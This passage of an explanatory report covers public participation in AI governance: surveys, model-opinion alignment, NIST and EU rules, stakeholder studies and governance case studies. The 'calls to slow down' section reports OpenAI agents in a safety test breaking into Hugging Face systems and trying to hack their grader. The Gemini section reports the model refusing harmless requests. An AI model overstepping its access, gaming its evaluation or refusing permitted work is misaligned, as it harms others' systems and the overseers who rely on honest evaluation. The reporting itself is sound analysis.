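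These answers are experts' impressions of their own field, so they don't measure what designers do. They are still awkward for the industry, because the respondents knew more about AI design than most critics and had less reason to think badly of it.

### Britain and the rest of the world

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024. It included extra Black and Asian respondents so that these groups would not be too small in the sample. In the survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of a product that posed a serious risk.

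Ethnic differences were large where a technology had a history of treating groups differently. Police use of facial recognition concerned 39% of the public, compared with 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents. This is consistent with rating experiments, which found that race matters most when the material concerns race. A survey with only a general question about regulating AI could easily fail to detect these differences.

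People's answers also depend on which government they have in mind. Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025 and found that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Much of the world would distrust AI rules settled between the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI.

In each round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer multiple-choice and open-ended questions online and vote on one another's answers. Participants have tended to trust chatbots more than the companies that make them, even though those companies decide how the chatbots behave. A round that covers 70 countries has about 14 participants per country on average, so the project can find concerns that recur around the world but can't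 reliably compare individual countries, such as Kenya and Peru.

### Comparing language models with survey respondents

Researchers also use polls to find out whose opinions a language model's answers resemble. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues set the pattern in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with N answers in order, such as "not at all" to "a great deal", the score is

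alignment = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers ÷ (N − 1))

The distance is how far people would have to move along the scale, on average, for the group's answers to match the model's. If 40% of a group choose the first of four answers, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth, while the model always gives the first, the average move is 0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 1 step out of a possible 3. The alignment is therefore 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

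Santurkar and colleagues found that the models differed from the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ over climate change. Training on human feedback had moved some of them towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people. The groups whose views the models matched worst included people over 65 and widowed people. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model's answers resembled those of Americans and Europeans more than those of people in most other countries. When the researchers asked it to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers moved closer to those of people there but sometimes relied on stereotypes.

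The score is flawed for divided groups because it can rate answers nobody chose as more representative than an answer half the group chose. If half of a group choose the first answer and half the fourth, a model that always gives the first scores 0.5, while a model that alternates between the second and third scores 0.67.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still have the problem. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well newer models predict the spread of people's answers across 20 datasets. On a scale where 0 is no better than assuming every answer is equally common and 100 is perfect, the best model scored about 41. Training models to follow instructions improved predictions on questions where most people agreed but worsened them on questions that divided people, where a substitute for public opinion would be most tempting. The extreme values that *The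 Economist* found in some models also suggest that newer models have not simply moved closer to the average person's views.

It is less clear how much this matters for safety. Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models often give different answers when they can reply freely than when they must pick an option, so a survey score may not predict what users see. It is also not obvious that a model should match public opinion, since few people would want it to give false medical advice in proportion to the number who believe it.

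### Knowing little and having other priorities

Many respondents say they know little about AI. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University's March poll of 1,397 adults, found that 34% said they knew just some about it and 19% hardly anything. Among the oldest generation, half said they knew hardly anything. Of those who said they knew a great deal, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything, which suggests that concern does not come mainly from ignorance. People rated their own knowledge, however, so some may have overestimated it.

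Knowledge matters more for detailed questions. A respondent can distrust a company that tests its own product without understanding the AI system, but choosing between a licensing agency and mandatory audits is harder. A pollster who presses people for an answer will get one even if they had no opinion beforehand.

Polls also don't measure how much people would give up to take part. Someone can sincerely believe that the public should decide about AI and still hope that other people will do the work. In the survey for Bores's group, AI ranked last among 13 issues voters cared about, even though half of the voters said it was moving too fast. Most people invited to a citizens' assembly decline.

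## What standards and laws ask for, and what organisations do

Most Americans want AI developers to meet independent safety standards, but the best-known American standard for managing AI risks is voluntary. That standard is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops technical guidance for industry. The framework divides risk management into governing (assigning responsibility), mapping (identifying possible harms), measuring (testing for them) and managing (deciding what to do).

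### NIST's advice on diverse teams

Under GOVERN 3.1, a diverse team should inform an organisation's decisions about AI risks at every stage. It lists "diversity of demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds" as examples. It sets no target for any of these, and the team only has to inform the decision, so a manager could hear its advice and ignore it.

NIST argues that people on a diverse team share their ideas and assumptions more openly, which makes it easier to notice problems. Its companion guide, the Playbook, as copied in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-3.1*, suggests that managers build such a team by adopting hiring policies that lead to a mix of demographic groups and specialities, protecting staff who raise concerns, and bringing in outsiders where the staff lack relevant experience. The guide also warns that other incentives can override these benefits unless senior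 leaders are committed to them.

The Playbook's references give only partial support for this advice. One is a 2020 field experiment by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, in which about 400 AI engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers found no evidence that women and minority engineers wrote less biased algorithms. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy, as Page's formula for crowd error predicts when people's mistakes vary together. The experiment therefore supports mixed teams that combine their members' work, but not hiring one Black engineer and expecting that engineer's code to be fairer.

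### The American turn against diversity provisions

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, which had directed agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms. He also ended diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in the federal government. The next day he ordered federal contractors to certify that they had no DEI programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. A false certification can lead to heavy penalties, so contractors have a reason to drop even programmes that are probably legal. A judge blocked parts of these orders in February, but an appeals court let them take effect in March.

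In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI risk framework, an instruction NIST acknowledges in a notice. On the same day, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", under which agencies should buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order concerns what the models produce, not who tests them, so a developer could comply and still use a diverse group of raters.

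NIST dropped the word "equity" from the final version of its digital identity guidelines, which cover how organisations check who someone is online. Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025) reports that the word had appeared more than 30 times in the first two drafts, but not in the 2017 version.

The risk framework has taken longer. In August 2026 NIST still displayed version 1.0 with a notice that it was being revised, and planned to update the Playbook only after the revision. On December 9, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, titled "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" because US agencies have begun to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) likewise calls the government's AI testing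 centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Until NIST finishes the new framework, GOVERN 3.1 remains in the latest final version, but the Action Plan leaves little room for its reference to demographics.

Changing a voluntary document can have legal effects. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, for example, a company accused of misusing AI may have a defence if it found the problem through its own review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. If NIST removes its advice on diverse teams, lawyers will have less reason to recommend such teams.

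In 2024 the White House budget office required federal agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI that could affect people's rights or safety. The policy that replaced this requirement in April 2025 drops the emphasis on underserved communities but still requires agencies to seek feedback from users and the public on "high-impact" AI.

Trump argues that DEI programmes discriminate illegally by putting race and sex before merit. He also argues that DEI makes AI less accurate, and his order on "woke AI" gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. This happened with Google's Gemini chatbot, and Google paused its ability to generate images of people in February 2024. But the example is a weak argument against diverse teams, because testers with more varied backgrounds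 and opinions might have noticed the problem before the public did.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the order uses the government's purchasing power to impose its own views and discourages companies from correcting real biases. "Ideological neutrality" is hard to apply, because if Black raters find an image more harmful than White raters do, a developer that follows either group has taken a side. There is not yet good evidence on whether the order has changed who tests models or what testers look for.

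### Choosing staff and raters by race

A company that agreed with GOVERN 3.1 still could not reserve jobs for Black applicants, because Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from hiring people or assigning work by race. An employer may require a particular sex, religion or national origin if the job truly depends on it, but the law makes no such exception for race.

Demographic matching poses a legal problem. In 1999 a US appeals court held a telemarketing company liable for assigning Black employees to call Black voters and White employees to call White voters. The company was liable even though it had not acted out of hostility. A developer that used race to decide which employees rate hate speech would be doing something similar.

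Hiring raters as freelancers may not avoid the problem, because the court in the telemarketing case relied on a different law, an 1866 statute that bars racial discrimination in contracts of all kinds. In 2024 the same court used that statute to block a contest that offered grants only to businesses owned by Black women. It is unclear whether judges would treat paid places in a research study the same way.

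Companies can take less legal risk by advertising in many communities, letting raters report their race voluntarily to check which groups are missing, and choosing people by testing what they notice, such as a coded reference to lynching. Asking applicants for "lived experience" is riskier. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal money against using such requirements as a substitute for race, though its guidance is not binding.

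British law is more flexible and lets an employer require that a worker be of a particular race if the job genuinely calls for it and the requirement is proportionate. European Union law lets member countries make a similar exception, although EU privacy law restricts collecting data on ethnicity.

### European duties to consult

The EU's AI Act has stronger penalties than anything in the American framework, but most of its provisions on participation are weak. The table also includes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the EU's July 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. "High-risk" systems include many that help decide who gets a job or welfare benefits.

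| Provision | What it covers | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work | Binding, but only a duty to inform |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights | Binding, but involving affected groups is only a suggestion |
| AI Act, Article 95 | Codes of conduct can promote diverse development teams and stakeholders' participation | Voluntary |
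| GDPR, Article 35 | Organisations assessing a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate" | Binding, with a large loophole |
| Code of practice | Developers should have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models | Voluntary to sign, with exceptions |

The European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act would have required organisations assessing a high-risk system to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, and to give bodies such as equality agencies six weeks to respond. The final Act has only a passage in the preamble stating that organisations "could" involve such groups. Its weaker duties may also take effect late, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay most rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027.

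Under the code of practice, evaluators need technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question, but they don't have to represent a mix of demographic groups. A developer may skip outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. About 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the code, but campaigners complained that model developers had separate meetings with the drafters.

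### Who writes the technical standards

The AI Act leaves many details to technical standards. Authorities will presume that a company complies with the Act if it follows the official European standards, so whoever writes them has considerable power. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi report on interviews with 50 AI standards experts, focusing on standards for fairness in language models.

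The main international committee on AI standards has a broad membership, with 45 participating countries and 25 observers. But the experts thought it had too few people from civil society, small companies and poorer countries, mainly because taking part requires so much time and money. One estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that big technology companies pay people to work on standards for 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

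Each country has one vote, but a multinational company can place its experts on several national committees and so influence several votes. Delegates from poorer countries often abstain because they have not followed the discussions closely enough. However, the experts said that one large company, OpenAI, was mostly absent, perhaps because it had little to gain from learning such slow procedures.

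Some experts said that attempts to include more people had further slowed a process that already takes 18 to 36 months, because newcomers who could not attend every meeting reopened questions that others had nearly settled. This supports the objection that participation causes delay, but part of the delay occurs because participants can't afford to keep coming. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and people from poorer countries, which would address that problem.

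Money would not resolve disputes about values. Under the American "four-fifths rule", an employer that selects 50% of White applicants may be suspected of discrimination if it selects fewer than 40% of Black applicants. One expert said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. Standards committees are used to settling technical disagreements, but many of the experts doubted that these committees could decide what is fair.

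### What practitioners say they do

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared published guidance with what people who build AI say they do. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups but no private companies. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each.

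Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance power over decisions, and 22 recommended it to anticipate risks better. The practitioners had more commercial motives. Their most common reason for involving people was to understand their needs (58%), while 48% wanted to make the system easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give people affected by the system some control over it.

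The practitioners mostly involved customers and users. Although 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved any such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. François and colleagues complained about a similar neglect of pedestrians in favour of drivers.

Developers also tended to involve outsiders late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), by which point developers had usually settled the system's purpose. None of the ten interviewees had worked out that purpose together with users or affected people, though three had used outsiders' views to check whether it made sense.

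Eight interviewees said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but found that management would "do a bit" only if bad press was going to affect the company's numbers. Another problem was pressure to find the answers managers wanted.

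The sample was mostly male and based in Britain, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Because the recruitment notices mentioned stakeholder involvement, people who already cared about it were probably more likely to respond, so ordinary practice may be worse than these figures suggest. The study did not focus on frontier developers, whose safety teams may work differently.

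Kallina and colleagues also report that practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group when their system affected it. This finding is weak because so few had involved anyone outside the groups usually included. For example, if 3 of the roughly 36 practitioners whose systems affected the public had involved the public, compared with 2 of the other 94, the first rate would be about four times the second, but the difference would probably still not be statistically significant.

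Participation can improve safety even when a company's motive is commercial. For example, someone testing a medical chatbot's buttons may notice that its advice is dangerous. Kallina and colleagues partly agree. They judge that current practice makes a medium contribution to anticipating risks, but only for the groups that companies choose to involve.

Earlier research on commercial AI labs is consistent with these findings. For *Going public*, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and experts in 2023. They found that companies used participation piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions, even where staff believed in participation. Universities may not do much better. In a review of 80 research articles cited by Kallina and colleagues, most projects involved stakeholders but did not let them influence the main objectives.

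### Who builds and tests AI

BlackPressUSA's *Responsible AI Development Requires a Seat at the Table for Black America* (2026) rests on the claim that Black Americans have limited representation where people shape AI. The available figures support this, but they are old and rarely cover the people who test models for safety. Google stated in its 2024 diversity report that its US workforce, including sales and all other staff, was 5.7% Black and 7.5% Latino, compared with about 14% and 19% of the US population.

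Kallina and colleagues write that 10% of Google's AI research staff are women and 2.5% are Black. But the 2019 report they cite, *Discriminating Systems*, gave the 2.5% figure for Google's whole workforce, so we can't tell from it what share of the company's AI researchers were Black, even in 2019.

By late 2025 Google, Microsoft and Meta had stopped publishing annual diversity figures. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published regular breakdowns by race. Large American employers have long had to report their staff's race and sex to the government, which keeps individual companies' reports confidential. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to tell whether the turn against DEI changes whom AI companies hire.

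Information about gender and country is slightly better. A 2024 analysis of about 1.6 million career profiles by interface, a European think tank, found that 22% of AI professionals worldwide were women. MacroPolo, an American think tank, examined authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers working in the United States had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. An AI lab can therefore have staff from many countries and still employ few Black or Latino Americans.

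There is no census of AI safety researchers. Surveys of the effective altruism movement, which overlaps with the field, give a rough indication of their demographics. In 2022, about two-thirds of respondents were men and about three-quarters were White, but many respondents did not work on AI, and many AI safety researchers do not belong to the movement. The British and American government testing bodies do not appear to publish data on their evaluators' race. Most US federal jobs are open only to citizens and nationals, which limits who the American body can hire.

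Data labellers are more likely to live in poorer countries, but contractors rarely publish figures. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had taken home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a safety filter. Some newer work pays far better. In late 2025 the recruitment company Mercor said it had more than 30,000 contractors, many of them doctors, lawyers or other specialists, who earned over $85 an hour on average.

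An industry that counted these workers as participants could truthfully call itself diverse, but it would be most diverse in the jobs with the least power to change a safety policy or stop a release.

### Participation-washing

Mona Sloane and colleagues named this kind of misleading claim "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first published in 2020. The term means using people's involvement to make a project look fair or democratic when they have little influence over it. The paper distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who pick out traffic lights to prove to a website that they are human are participating as workers, because their answers can train image-recognition systems. They are unpaid and often do not know they are helping.

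Sloane and colleagues want companies to recognise and pay for the work participants do, fit consultation to the setting, and, if they claim to be pursuing justice, build lasting relationships with communities. By this standard, a single weekend of public red teaming may be worthwhile as work or consultation, but a company shouldn't describe it as sharing power.

In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues warn that participation can extract knowledge and data from a community without giving that community more power. One of their more hopeful examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech, which Te Hiku used to build speech-recognition tools. It refused to sell the recordings to outside companies and wrote a licence requiring any use of them to benefit Māori people. The contributors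 supplied data, as raters do, but an organisation from their own community decided how it was used.

Practitioners have some good replies. A company that runs a usability test has not promised anyone power, so calling the test participation-washing would be unfair. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed also worried about exploiting participants, a worry that can make doing nothing seem more ethical. It is easier to identify the community behind a Māori speech tool than the community affected by a chatbot with users in nearly every country.

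Participation is difficult for these reasons, but that doesn't justify overstating participants' role. A company could avoid most of the problem by publishing what participants were allowed to decide, what they recommended and what changed as a result, as OpenAI partly did after its public-input trial.

### Representatives for people whom AI systems judge

A stronger remedy would give affected people a recognised position before the decision is made. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), a policy memo by Anna Lenhart, focuses on systems that help decide matters such as jobs, housing vouchers and bail. A decision subject is a person about whom such a system makes or informs a decision, such as a voucher applicant.

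Lenhart's model is the Patient Representative Program of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. During the AIDS epidemic, patients dying while they waited for treatments demanded a say in how researchers tested drugs. The FDA now recruits and trains patients to advise on matters such as how to design trials, what they should measure, and whether a drug's benefits justify its risks.

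AI systems raise similar questions about what to measure. Suppose that a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. In each of two groups of 100 people, it catches 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do go on to reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
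| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Share of people who would not reoffend but are flagged | 20% | 5% |

By the first two measures, the software treats the groups equally, but an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. When reoffending rates differ like this, imperfect software cannot equalise all three measures. Statisticians can explain the conflict, but people harmed by the errors can help judge which error is worse. A defendant who has spent a month in jail because of a false flag may disagree with the victim of a defendant whom the software failed to flag.

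Lenhart proposes that the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, try including decision subject representatives when it buys AI systems. NIST would test a similar arrangement for writing standards, and Congress could provide for representatives in future AI laws. Choosing people because an AI system has judged them, rather than by their race, should also reduce the legal risk.

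One weakness of the comparison with medicines is that most AI systems do not need approval before they are sold. A new drug needs the FDA's approval, so patient representatives advise a regulator that can keep it off the market. Government purchasing is a sensible place to start because a government agency can refuse to buy a system, but this would not help someone rejected by a private employer's software.

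Even the FDA can overrule its advisers. In 2020, none of the 11 voting members of an advisory committee agreed that a key trial could serve as the primary evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked, but the FDA approved the drug the next year. Some patient groups had campaigned for approval, and some had received money from the drug's maker. Representatives for AI systems would need protection from the same conflict of interest. Mansbridge's argument for having several members of a group instead of one also applies to them.

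Kallina and colleagues suggest requiring developers to report, at the very start of a project, how they agreed its purpose with the people it would affect. Their survey gives some reason to think legal pressure would work, because practitioners who involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements ranked this motive among their most important. But companies could meet a reporting duty with a well-written form alone. Representatives would have more influence if an agency could not buy a system until its supplier had answered their objections, and more still if they could vote on the purchase.

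## Cases in which a few people held the decision

Surveys of practitioners show how companies usually treat outsiders, but they show little about what happens when the person in charge and a critic want opposite things. Five prominent disputes give a better idea, though famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose small groups make 1,000 decisions and 20 end in scandal, while broad panels make 50 and 5 do. The small groups would produce four times as many scandals, even though their failure rate was 2% and the panels' was 10%. A release that somebody quietly stopped may also never make the news. Nobody can rerun a dispute with different people in charge, so cases are better evidence of who had power than of whether someone else would have used it more wisely.

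### Google and Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades* and one of the best-known Black women in AI research, led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. They wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper warned that large language models, which Google was building, used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudices from more text than anyone could check, and wrote so fluently that readers would credit them with understanding.

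Google's researchers needed the company's approval to publish. Someone at Google approved the paper for submission to a conference, but in November managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies that their work on diversity was changing nothing. On December 2 Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

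Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, defended the decision. He said the authors had given reviewers a day instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. A company has good reason to check papers that carry its name. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for how well they covered earlier research. That month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics", and that a manager had told one paper's authors to "strike a positive tone".

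More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for leading some staff to question their place at the company, and Google later changed how it handled sensitive departures. In February 2021 it also dismissed Mitchell, saying that she had copied confidential files. The paper came out the next month with Gebru's name on it.

Google had hired Gebru to find problems, but her managers decided whether she could tell anyone outside the company about them. Their power had limits, because the dispute probably brought the paper far more readers than it would otherwise have had. The case is weaker evidence about race and gender, because Gebru was a Black woman, a severe critic of Google's products, and an employee who had threatened to leave, and there was no White man in the same position for comparison. No one can know whether Google would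 have built its models differently if it had welcomed the paper.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had much more formal power than Gebru did. The company raised money from investors, but a nonprofit controlled it, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Greg Brockman, the chairman, resigned in protest. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.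 Altman returned within five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat.

Far more people signed the letter than voted to dismiss Altman, so wider participation favoured the chief executive over the board that oversaw him. The employees knew the company well, but many were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. The directors barely explained their decision, so the employees had little evidence to weigh against their financial interest.

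Toner gave a fuller explanation in 2024, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors were using their power for its intended purpose. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. It concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, so outsiders can't properly weigh the two accounts.

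The only two women on OpenAI's board left, and the first three members of the new board were men. Three women joined in March 2024, when Altman also regained his seat. It would be hard to attribute any later decision to the change in gender balance, because the new directors also differed from the old ones in experience and in how they were chosen.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and a safety committee can halt a release. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors to put the mission before shareholders' returns in decisions about safety. The old board had no comparable agreement with officials who could go to court. But most of the foundation's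 directors also sat on the company's board, and the staff and investors who defeated the directors in 2023 could still threaten to leave.

### Gemini's pictures of people

The failure of Google's Gemini image generator, which President Trump later cited in his order against "woke AI", resulted from an attempt to correct a real bias. Early image generators tended to show doctors and executives as White men. In 2022 OpenAI adjusted DALL-E 2 to show a wider range of people when a request did not specify race or gender. Google made a similar adjustment to Gemini, which began producing pictures of people in February 2024. Users who asked for a German soldier from 1943 got pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform.

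Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. He did not say who had chosen or approved the tuning. Users could not see it, so they could object only after it had failed.

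Google had reason to make some adjustment, because a model that draws 95 of every 100 doctors as White men also has a default, even if nobody chose it. Concentrated control let Google withdraw the feature quickly, although Google took six months to restore it, at first for paying subscribers.

Critics suspected that Google's employees were too alike politically to notice the problem, or too frightened to mention it. This is possible, but Google has published no record of who tested the feature or what they said. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, mostly blamed a lack of thorough testing. Anyone, whatever their race or politics, could have found the flaw by typing in a few requests based on a history textbook.

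The case is a useful warning that diversity among the people in a picture is not evidence of diversity in the team that made the rules. It is weaker evidence of how often such adjustments fail, because an absurd picture, such as one of a Black Nazi, spreads quickly, while yet another picture of a White doctor goes unnoticed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in February 2026 the two sides failed to agree.

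Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to choose targets without a human. He also said the law had not caught up with AI, which can take scattered records that the government may legally buy and combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department replied that the law and its own policies already restricted both activities, and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Both arguments have some force. The department's side is accountable to voters, who can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. However, allowing "any lawful purpose" gives little protection where the law has gaps.

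Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and several lawsuits followed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Meanwhile, SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google signed their own agreements with the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal therefore applied to Claude, but could not prevent the use of other AI for either purpose.

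In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

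These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier. They do not decide whether an AI system should select targets. Congress could decide that with a law binding the department and every supplier. Such a law would also give the public an indirect say, which it did not have in Anthropic's policy or the department's terms.

### The calls to slow down

Later in 2026, the heads of two rival companies asked for limits on their whole industry. During a safety test that summer, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet. He also wanted to slow down because AI had begun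 to speed up the development of its successors.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. On September 23, eleven days after the essay appeared, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

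One reasonable argument for letting company leaders raise the alarm is that they see unreleased models and failed experiments that nobody else does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a leading company can get others to follow its example. When Anthropic recruits someone because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. This may well happen, but Amodei has an interest in believing it.

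Dave Karpf agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to trusting him with the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of development can help whichever company is ahead. This does not make the proposal wrong, and a limit that outsiders could check would be worth having even if Amodei's motives were mixed.

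Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That leaves Anthropic to make the most important judgement, which is whether it can do so.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The first of Amodei's three steps is to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. They would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third is for those countries' governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and by November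 Amodei had reported that evaluators had started work. OpenAI has promised similar access.

This is an improvement on testing a model shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident happened during a test, so examining the finished product would have been too late. Staff may also speak more freely to someone who works in the same office than to someone who sends a questionnaire.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors work for an authority that can fine a bank or restrict its business. The evaluators rely on a company's invitation, so they gain information but cannot stop anything. Their usefulness will therefore depend on whether they can publish criticism that the company dislikes, a freedom Gebru lacked. It will also depend on whether they come from the same small research community as the developers and share its blind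 spots.

### The White House accord

The White House brought more companies together, on easier terms. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" in the title means AI.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promise to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the staff who oversee this enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems. They also promise outside audits and a committee of independent board members to review internal reports on the controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement.

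Trump argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misused them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a more independent defence in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calling the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. The accord at least included Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had publicly opposed new regulation. The need to win their agreement is probably also why it commits its signatories to so little.

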